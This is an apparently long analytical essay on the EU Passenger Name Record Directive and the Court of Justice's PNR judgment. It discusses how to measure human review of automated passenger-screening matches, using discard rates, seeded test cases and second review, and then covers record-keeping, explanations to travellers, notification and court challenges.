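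Nobody can yet observe how the two stages work in practice because ETIAS has not launched. In July 2026 eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's shared border databases, said a launch that year was no longer feasible, according to Price (2026) in *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement*. Price expected processing to take anything from minutes to 30 days if officials wanted an interview. In August the EU postponed the launch indefinitely, Euronews reported in *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). In *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, Corry (2026) attributes the postponement to technical failure in the Entry/Exit System, the new register of non-EU visitors' border crossings. On 14 October the launch still had no confirmed date and the application portal remained closed, according to Corry (2026) in *ETIAS launch delayed again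 as border control warns of scam sites*.

The Central Unit and the national units could use the delay to run invented applications through both stages and count their mistakes before any real traveller depends on the result.

### What a discard rate proves

The European Commission reported that the computers flagged 0.25% of passengers in 2018 and the units forwarded 0.04% to the police and other authorities. In 2019 the shares were 0.59% and 0.11%. Out of every 10,000 passengers in 2019, the computers flagged 59, reviewers discarded 48 and the authorities received 11. The discard rate was 84% in 2018 and 81% in 2019. Five in six is 83%, so the Court's phrase "at least five out of six" (paragraph 106) slightly overstates the 2019 rate, even after allowing for rounding.

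That small difference matters little, because the Commission warned that states did not compile their statistics uniformly and that some units received data from more airlines than others. A bigger problem is that the Court treated the discarded matches as ones that had proved "incorrect". Reviewers also discard matches because an offence is too minor or because a booking lacks the birth date needed to confirm the person's identity. Some of those matches identified the right person, and some of the matches that reviewers forwarded were wrong. The figure records reviewers' decisions, which nobody checked.

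The newer German figures show how hard a discard rate is to interpret. In 2022 reviewers forwarded 87,845 of the 441,608 database matches, a discard rate of 80%. In 2024 they forwarded about 90,000 of 207,409, a discard rate of 57%. Improved software may have produced fewer useless matches, reviewers may have become more lenient, or officials may have changed how they count. The stable number of forwarded matches favours the first explanation but does not prove it, because the unit processed 548 million passenger records in 2024, up from 424 million in 2022.

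The members of parliament who asked about the 2022 figures called the forwarded matches true positives because they had passed a manual check, which assumes the reviewers were right. Arrests are not much help as a test either, because a correct match often leads to no arrest. Under many alerts, officers only have to note where someone is travelling. heise online's *BKA*, a report on the German unit's work in 2024, gives 1,525 arrests, about one for every 59 database matches that reviewers forwarded.

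The Court and European Digital Rights (EDRi) drew opposite conclusions from the five-in-six figure. At paragraph 123, the Court accepted that false matches and missed suspects may limit the system's suitability, but held that they do not make it unsuitable, because screening had already identified passengers who posed a risk. At paragraph 124, it relied on the human check to deal with the errors. EDRi considered the error rate ample evidence that automated analysis is unsuitable and fails the test of necessity. It also objected that the Court set no standard of precision and overlooked confirmation bias and the "presumption to intervene" that affects police who work with such technology.

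Screening can be useful even when five of every six matches are wrong, provided that someone can find the right person among the six without harming the other five. If one passenger in 10,000 is someone the police are rightly looking for, and one in six matched passengers is, such people are more than 1,600 times as common among the matches as among all passengers.

EDRi's objection about precision is harder to answer. If reviewers had discarded 99 of every 100 matches, the Court's reasoning would apparently still have held, as long as the review worked. Paragraphs 198 and 201 require units to target their rules and reduce false matches as far as possible, but they set no false-match rate above which a unit must switch a rule off.

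A unit's discard rate can reveal little about the quality of its review. In a hypothetical example, two units each receive 6,000 automated matches, of which 300 are true, and each discards 5,000. Reviewers in the careful unit read the files, while those in the random unit forward every sixth match without looking.

| | Careful unit | Random unit |
|---|---|---|
| Matches discarded | 5,000 (83%) | 5,000 (83%) |
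| True matches forwarded, out of 300 | 270 | about 50 |
| False matches forwarded, out of 5,700 | 730 | about 950 |
| Share of forwarded matches that are true | 27% | 5% |
| Share of discards that are correct | 99.4% | 95% |

Both units could tell a court that they reject five matches in six. The random unit could also truthfully say that 95% of its discards were correct, because 95% of all its matches were false. Feedback from the police would show the difference, since they would find about 50 true cases in 1,000 matches from the random unit and 270 in 1,000 from the other. Without that feedback or any check of the discards, 250 wanted people could pass through the random unit unnoticed.

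A very low discard rate is more informative. If reviewers discarded almost no matches of a type that is often wrong, that would be strong evidence that review was failing.

### Seeded cases

A unit can measure its reviewers' accuracy with seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers that it places unannounced among real ones. For a database match, whoever invents the booking and the alert knows whether they describe the same person. For a rule match, experienced people should agree beforehand on whether the recorded facts support a reasonable suspicion. They should leave out borderline files, since a reviewer who disagrees with them on one may not be wrong.

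Test bookings should be invented, not taken from old passengers' records, because the Directive allows units to process real bookings only for listed purposes, and testing staff is not one of them. If a reviewer forwards a test case, software must stop it before it reaches the police, or officers may go to a gate to meet an invented passenger. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests.

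Suppose a unit seeds 60 false cases over three months and reviewers forward nine of them, or 15%. Sixty cases are a small sample, so the reviewers' true error rate could be somewhat higher or lower. Wilson's method, a standard way of calculating the range, uses the formula

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (0.15), n is the number of cases (60) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 17.1% plus or minus 9.0 points, or about 8% to 26%. With 600 cases and the same share of errors, the range would narrow to about 12% to 18%.

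Such a range helps managers avoid hasty conclusions. If reviewers forwarded only five of 60 false cases in the next quarter, managers might credit their new training course, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. Judging individual reviewers is harder still. If six reviewers each had ten test cases and all had a 15% error rate, each would have roughly a one in five chance of a perfect score and nearly the same chance of making three or more mistakes. A manager who rewarded the first result and reprimanded the second would mostly be responding to chance.

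False cases alone cannot distinguish the careful unit from the random one. The careful unit forwards 12.8% of its false matches and the random unit 16.7%, and both figures lie well inside the range of 8% to 26%. A unit that discarded every match would score best on false cases. If each unit also received 40 seeded true cases, the careful one would forward about 36 and the random one about seven, with ranges of 77% to 96% and 9% to 32% respectively. A test therefore needs false cases to measure how many innocent people the unit exposes to a search, and true cases to check whether its reviewers recognise a good match.

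Too many true cases would spoil the test, because reviewers used to rare true matches would probably pay more attention if they suddenly saw one every hour. A hundred test cases would be hard to notice in a queue of 6,000.

Seeded cases can also test for discrimination without data on real passengers' origins. The unit writes 40 files in two versions that are identical except for the passenger's name, and randomly assigns the two versions of each file to different reviewers. Suppose reviewers forward only the version with an Arabic name in ten pairs and only the version with a Dutch name in two. If names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about four times in 100. That would be a reason to repeat the test with more pairs and to ask the reviewers concerned how they reached their decisions.

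The person who runs the tests should have no stake in the results. The European Commission reported that data protection officers in many units already help review pre-determined criteria, and observed that an officer is likely to be more independent if she does not report to the head of the unit. Such an officer, or the national supervisory authority, could write the test cases and keep the answers.

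### Blind second review of real cases

Test cases show how reviewers handle made-up files, which cover only the situations their designers thought of. To learn how reviewers handle real files, a unit can give a random sample of them to a second reviewer who does not see the first decision. Suppose two reviewers assess the same 200 matches. They discard the same 150, forward the same 20, and each forwards 15 that the other discards. They agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%.

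Agreement on 85% of files sounds better than it is, because reviewers who discard most matches will often agree by chance. Each reviewer forwarded 17.5% of the files, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 71%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so zero means no better than chance and one means complete agreement. Here it is (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. Two reviewers in the random unit would agree on 72% of their files and have a kappa of about zero.

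When reviewers often disagree about the same case, a passenger's treatment depends on who opens the file, which is hard to reconcile with the uniform practice that paragraph 205 requires. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, for example if they share a distrust of young men with one-way tickets. The unit should read the disagreements as well as count them, because a cluster around one rule may mean that the rule or the review criteria are unclear.

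Discards need to be sampled separately, because otherwise nobody looks at them again. If a second reviewer rechecked 200 of the random unit's 5,000 discards, she would expect to find about ten true matches, compared with one in the careful unit. If she found none, the unit could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of its discards were mistakes, but that could still mean up to 75 missed matches out of 5,000. The calculation also assumes that she would recognise a true match.

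For some database matches, border checks test a reviewer's decision better than a colleague could. If a reviewer discarded a match with a Schengen alert and the passport then produced the same alert on arrival, she was probably wrong about the passenger's identity. If the border police reported these cases to the unit, it could count such mistakes without making up test files. The count would still miss travellers on false passports and most travellers on flights within the Schengen area.

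Rule matches have no such check. Customs officers could tell the unit which passengers they had searched at random, and the unit could check whether it had discarded matches for any of them. But if customs searched one passenger in 1,000 at random, only about five of 5,000 discarded passengers would be among them, and finding nothing in those five searches would be almost no evidence about the other 4,995.

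## Records, explanations and challenges in court

Seeded cases and second reviews measure how well a unit's reviewers work in general, but a judge, inspector or traveller who questions a particular match has to rely on the file its reviewer left.

The PNR Directive of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union requires little of that file, and its provisions on documentation and logs do not mention the reasons for a decision. Article 13(5) requires each unit to document its systems and procedures, including at least who works there, what data each person may open and which requests other authorities have made. Article 13(6) requires a log of every collection, consultation, disclosure and erasure of passenger data. For consultations and disclosures, the log must show the purpose, date and time and, as far as possible, who opened or sent the data and who received them.

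In paragraph 207 of the PNR judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 13(5) as also requiring units to document all processing connected with screening, expressly including the individual review, so that others can verify its lawfulness and the unit can monitor itself. The Court did not list what this documentation must contain, but much of that follows from its purpose. A log showing only that an officer opened a booking at 08:40 does not let anyone verify the grounds for suspicion or the check for discrimination.

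### Two entries for one match

Smugglers carry live young European eels, an endangered species, to Asia in suitcases. Suppose a unit has a rule for finding these smugglers, and it flags a man who is flying from Brussels to Hong Kong, has paid for four suitcases and returns the next evening. The reviewer confirms the match, and her file could contain either of these entries.

| | Bare entry | Adequate entry |
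|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and time | Reviewer 31, 12 February, 09:14 | Reviewer 31, 12 February, opened 08:40, decided 09:14 |
| Match | Rule match | Rule W-4, version 3: listed route, stay under two nights, three or more suitcases |
| Offence and link with air travel | None given | Trafficking in endangered species, maximum sentence above three years; the animals would travel in the hold |
| Facts for the suspicion | None given | Four suitcases for one night, during the eel fishing season |
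| Facts against it | None given | Company email address; trade fair in Hong Kong that week |
| Discrimination | "No" | Name and nationality played no part; no open warning about this rule |
| Reason for the decision | "Suspicion confirmed" | He lands on the last afternoon of the fair, too late to exhibit |
| Sent to | Customs | Customs, with the facts for and against |

The bare entry, together with an automatic access log, would probably satisfy Article 13(6). It would not satisfy paragraph 207, because an inspector could establish only that someone had made a decision. The adequate entry is better because she could use it to look up the dates of the fair and conclude that the reviewer's reasoning was weak. A company might well send an employee on the last day to pack up its stand, with empty suitcases for the samples.

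The version number matters because units revise their rules. If W-4 later requires five suitcases, an inspector who tests the man's booking against the current rule will wrongly conclude that the software malfunctioned. The time matters because it shows whether the reviewer wrote her reasons before customs officers opened the luggage, as she should. If she wrote them after the officers found eels, she might remember a stronger suspicion than she had. Later corrections should therefore appear beside the original entry and not replace it.

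If a good record took three minutes to write, recording all of Germany's database matches for 2024 would have taken more than 10,000 hours, or three to four people working eight hours every day of the year. Most of those matches need much less time, because a reviewer who discards a namesake can tick "different date of birth". Reviewers need to write the longer record for confirmed matches and for rule matches that they discard on judgement.

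The law is less clear on how long the unit may keep the reviewer's note. The European Data Protection Board considers that the five-year period for logs and other documentation still applies after the PNR judgment, although the judgment restricted the storage of bookings. A reviewer's note is documentation, but it also repeats parts of the booking. The Board adds that a change in circumstances may require a unit to delete a suspect's booking early. An unsuccessful search could be such a change, so the unit might have to erase the evidence just when the traveller had a reason to sue. To avoid this, the unit could move the note and the relevant extract to an archive that only inspectors and courts could open. Article 13(6) already limits the use of logs in a similar way, to purposes such as verification and auditing.

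### Who checks the records

The unit appoints the data protection officer, and she can read a file on the day of the decision. Passengers may contact her with any question about their data. The PNR judgment gives her access to the criteria and databases as well as the bookings, so in the eel case she could examine the rule and the reasoning together. She may refer processing she considers unlawful to the national supervisory authority, but the PNR Directive does not give her the power to withdraw a match or switch off a rule.

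Under Article 15, the supervisory authority, which is outside the unit, must investigate travellers' complaints and tell them the outcome within a reasonable time. It may also inspect and audit a unit on its own initiative, and the unit must hand over its documentation and logs on request. For reviewed matches, inspections without a complaint are probably more useful, because travellers can rarely complain about a match they don't know about.

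Paragraph 209 also requires the police and customs to satisfy themselves that the screening and the review were lawful, and a court examines the case if the traveller sues. Irion (2022) observes in *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* that the Court placed much confidence in these checks. That confidence depends on the file, because everyone who later checks a match starts from the same one. If it contains only a bare entry, four bodies could examine it in turn without learning why the reviewer suspected the traveller.

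If a reviewer recorded no reason for a decision, that should count against the unit. Article 4(4) of the Law Enforcement Directive requires the authority responsible for processing personal data to be able to demonstrate that it complied with the basic principles, including lawfulness. If the unit could answer a challenge by saying that its reviewers are experienced, the traveller would have to disprove reasons that nobody had recorded.

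### Approval for stored bookings

The checks on a reviewed match are separate from the approval that police need to get a booking from the unit's store. A detective who asks for a suspect's past flights must give reasons, and except in urgent cases, a court or an independent administrative body must approve the request before the unit releases anything. The Directive requires this approval only for bookings more than six months old, but the Court extended the requirement to newer ones.

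The approving body must be a neutral third party with no role in the investigation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held at paragraph 245 that a Passenger Information Unit cannot be that body because of its links with the police and customs. A later check by the unit's data protection officer cannot replace prior approval because it cannot prevent an unjustified disclosure. The European Data Protection Board would also exclude an independent officer who works within a body that is not independent. It wants the approving body to have enough staff, money and knowledge of police work.

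A reviewer can forward a match without outside approval. A police officer on secondment to the unit may therefore send a flagged traveller's details to his own force, while a detective needs approval from a judge or an independent body to see one stored booking. The difference has a practical justification, because screening has to finish before the passenger leaves the airport. But it also makes the later checks on individual review more important.

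Both procedures apply when a reviewer has discarded a match and the police later request the same traveller's booking. Under paragraph 218, a request for stored data must rest on new circumstances. An approving judge can tell whether a tip about the Hong Kong trip is new only if the unit recorded what it already knew. For serious crime, the request must also rest on objective material that supports a reasonable suspicion of the person. For terrorism, it is enough that the data could contribute effectively to combating it in a given case. Approval on that basis does not show whether the original match was sound.

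### Explanations before a case reaches court

Suppose customs officers open the man's four suitcases and find catalogues. Under paragraph 210, the authorities must make sure he can understand how the pre-determined criteria, the software and the review criteria work, so that he can decide with full knowledge of the relevant facts whether to sue. They need not show him the criteria themselves at this stage.

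A notice that "passengers may be selected for security reasons" would not help the passenger decide anything. The authorities could instead tell him that software compares bookings with patterns that investigators associate with particular crimes, and that these may concern the route, length of stay and luggage. They could add that an official looks for ordinary explanations before anyone informs customs. He could then infer that the catalogues and the trade fair were relevant, without learning how many suitcases trigger the rule.

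It is less clear whether the authorities must also tell him which of these factors applied to him. Paragraph 210 refers to how the criteria and programs work, which suggests a general explanation. But in that paragraph the Court drew on *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (C-225/19), a 2020 ruling on the reasons owed to individual visa applicants. The Netherlands had refused visas to two applicants because another member state considered them a threat, and the refusals identified neither the state nor its reasons. The Court held that the Netherlands had to tell the applicants which state had objected, on what specific ground and, where appropriate, the essence of its reasons.

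Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, concludes from this precedent that the duty extends to how the system reached its decision about the particular person. That seems the better reading, because a traveller who knows only how screening generally works cannot judge whether it went wrong in his case, and the Court wanted him to decide with full knowledge of the facts whether to bring a challenge. The authorities could tell him the main reason, such as "a short stay with a lot of luggage", without revealing the rule's thresholds.

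The visa judgment also matters when units pass matches to each other, as Article 9(1) of the Directive requires. If the Dutch unit reviewed a match and Belgian police stopped and searched the passenger, he would have to know where the review took place. In the visa cases, the Court held that Dutch judges could not examine whether the other state's objection was justified, because that was a matter for that state's courts. If the same division applied to passenger matches, a traveller might have to challenge the search in Brussels and bring a separate lawsuit in The Hague over the match.

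The Court has required more explanation for automated commercial decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be.

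Such an explanation would be unusually useful to the man with the suitcases, who would learn that bringing two suitcases instead of four would have kept him off the list, but it would be just as useful to an eel smuggler trying to avoid detection. The ruling interprets Article 15 of the GDPR, which does not govern screening by a Passenger Information Unit. The right of access in Article 14 of the Law Enforcement Directive omits the GDPR's reference to the logic of an automated decision. A traveller could still use part of the ruling's reasoning, that an explanation must describe what actually happened to his data in terms he can follow. If a company claims this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. A unit that claimed secrecy could do the same.

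### Evidence in court

If the traveller sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind the authorities' decision, including the pre-determined criteria and the operation of the software, under paragraph 211. The traveller must be able to examine the same material, except in the case of threats to state security. That exception limits only the traveller's access, so the authorities may not withhold any of this material from the judge, however sensitive it is.

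The Court cited *ZZ* (C-300/11), decided on 4 June 2013. The United Kingdom had refused entry, on public security grounds, to a man with French and Algerian nationality. A special tribunal rejected his appeal, relying partly on evidence that neither he nor his own lawyers could see. The Court of Justice did not prohibit this, but it required the authorities to prove to the judge that disclosure would in fact harm state security. If they fail to prove this and still withhold the evidence, the judge must decide the case without it.

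*ZZ* also requires, as a minimum, that the person in any event learn the essence of the grounds against him. Paragraph 211 cites an earlier part of that judgment and does not repeat the minimum, but this gives a government only a weak argument for telling a passenger suspected of terrorism nothing at all. The minimum comes from the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter, which paragraph 211 is meant to protect. Three months after the PNR judgment, the Court again required that the person learn at least the substance of secret information used against him, in a Hungarian case about the withdrawal of refugee status (C-159/21).

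Eel smuggling does not threaten the security of the state, and neither do most drug cases. Read literally, paragraph 211 would therefore entitle the man with the suitcases to see rule W-4, including its thresholds. A smuggling network could exploit this by sending a courier carrying only clothes and suing over the search to learn the rule. The Court did not discuss this problem. A judge could limit disclosure to the single rule that selected the claimant, in the version that applied on the day, and the unit could then change that rule. Refusing all disclosure would be harder to justify, since the traveller could not argue that the rule discriminates without knowing what it selects for.

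In its March 2025 statement, the European Data Protection Board recommended that the competent authorities establish clear and precise regulations, with procedural safeguards, to balance these interests. It accepted that exceptions may apply both before and during court proceedings. That is sensible, but the statement does not specify when an authority may withhold a rule's thresholds in an ordinary criminal matter, the question a unit's lawyers are most likely to ask. A regulation should settle this before the first case, because a court will otherwise have to choose between keeping a rule secret and protecting a traveller's rights.

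### Matches that travellers never hear of

Travellers can use all these rights only if they know something happened. They will notice if customs officers search their suitcases, though the officers may not mention the match, but they won't notice if the alert requires only a discreet check or if the reviewer reads their whole booking and discards the match. The Directive requires a unit to tell passengers about a data breach that is likely to put them at high risk, but does not require it to tell them about a match.

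In *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, Thönnes (2022) writes that paragraph 210 of the PNR judgment "seems to introduce notification requirements" for positive matches. He objects that the Directive contains no such requirements, and cites them as an example of the Court inventing limits when it should have annulled the law. He discloses that he used to work for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German organisation that has organised litigation against passenger screening. Kuşkonmaz reads the same paragraph as creating a duty to explain decisions and does not describe a duty to give notice of matches. Irion reads it as making documentation a precondition for going to court, although the paragraph does not mention documentation.

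Thönnes has a good argument, because people cannot decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to contest a match they have never heard of. But paragraph 210 follows two paragraphs about decisions by the police and other competent authorities, and it refers to an administrative procedure in which the person is already involved. The European Data Protection Board repeats the paragraph and recommends "comprehensive information" for the persons concerned, but does not say that units must notify them of each match.

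Opinion 1/15, on the draft agreement with Canada, can be used to argue for or against individual notification. The Court required Canada to notify passengers individually if it used their data beyond the routine border checks or disclosed them to other authorities, as soon as this could no longer jeopardise an investigation. For the routine checks, the Court accepted general information. A unit that discards a match has done nothing beyond screening, so general information would be enough. A unit that forwards one has disclosed a passenger's data to another authority, which looks much more like the situation in which Canada had to notify. However, the Court did not repeat this requirement in the PNR judgment, although it had already set it out in Opinion 1/15.

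The judgment probably does not require a notice for every match. It does in effect require one when the authorities take a decision that seriously affects the traveller, because he could not otherwise rely on paragraph 210. Legislators could go further and require a delayed notice for every confirmed match, unless a judge or supervisor agrees that the investigation still needs secrecy. The case for notifying people of discarded matches is weaker. Germany would have had to send about 117,000 notices in 2024 for database matches alone, mostly to people whose only connection with the case was a similar name, and the unit would have needed their current addresses.

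A traveller who suspects a match can request their data under Article 13(1), which gives every passenger a right of access. Vogiatzoglou, Quezada Tavárez and colleagues (2020) studied this right because there was little evidence of how it works in practice against police and security bodies. In *From Theory To Practice*, they describe it as paving the way for other rights, such as correction and erasure. It is of limited use for discarded matches, because the unit may have deleted both the booking and the result after six months.

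The police may also restrict access to protect an investigation. The traveller can then ask the supervisory authority to check on his behalf, but it may tell him only that it has carried out the necessary verifications. In another case brought with the Ligue des droits humains (C-333/22, 2023), the Court of Justice held that such a reply is a binding decision that he can challenge in court. Dimitrova and de Hert's *Real transparency and real oversight of law enforcement data* examines whether this indirect route can fully replace direct access under the European Convention on Human Rights. It notes that the European Court of Human Rights has recently set stricter requirements for effective oversight by supervisory authorities.

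### Cases brought by individuals

An association, rather than a traveller complaining about a match, brought the lawsuit behind the PNR judgment. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains that Belgian law allows associations to challenge legislation directly, without the involvement of anyone it has affected. The judges could therefore examine the entire system, but they never had to decide whether a particular reviewer had good reasons for a decision.

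Individuals have also sued. Kuşkonmaz listed five such cases as pending before the Court of Justice in 2023, three against the airline Lufthansa and two against the German state. A sixth was named after Slovenia's human rights ombudsman. These cases concerned whether passenger screening as a whole is compatible with EU law. Anyone who has bought a ticket can raise that question, because the airline sends every passenger's booking to the authorities. But a traveller can claim that a reviewer wrongly confirmed a match only if they have found out about it and there is a file that shows what the reviewer did.

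Court rulings on other systems give some idea of how such a claim might go. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled for Ed Bridges, a campaigner who had been near South Wales Police's face recognition cameras but did not claim that the software had wrongly matched him. The court found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. It also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. The force pointed out that an officer checked every match, but the court considered this insufficient, partly because people also make mistakes identifying faces.

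The American case of Rahinah Ibrahim shows that a traveller can prove an error when a court sees the original record. Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, tried to board a flight in San Francisco in January 2005, and police detained her because her name was on the government's No Fly List. She sued, and the government resisted disclosure for years. In 2014 the trial judge found that an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form. The agent learned of his mistake only when lawyers questioned him in 2013. The computer had matched the right woman to the list, so a reviewer who checked only her identity would have confirmed the match.

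Later in 2014, in *Latif v Holder*, a federal court in Oregon held that the government's complaints procedure for people on the No Fly List was inadequate because it neither confirmed that they were on the list nor gave reasons. The government then began telling American citizens and permanent residents who had been refused boarding whether they were on the list, and giving them an unclassified summary of the reasons where it considered this possible. The plaintiffs could bring their case because an airline had turned them away. A traveller whom the authorities only watch is not turned away, and would have to learn of the match from a notice, an access request or an inspector.
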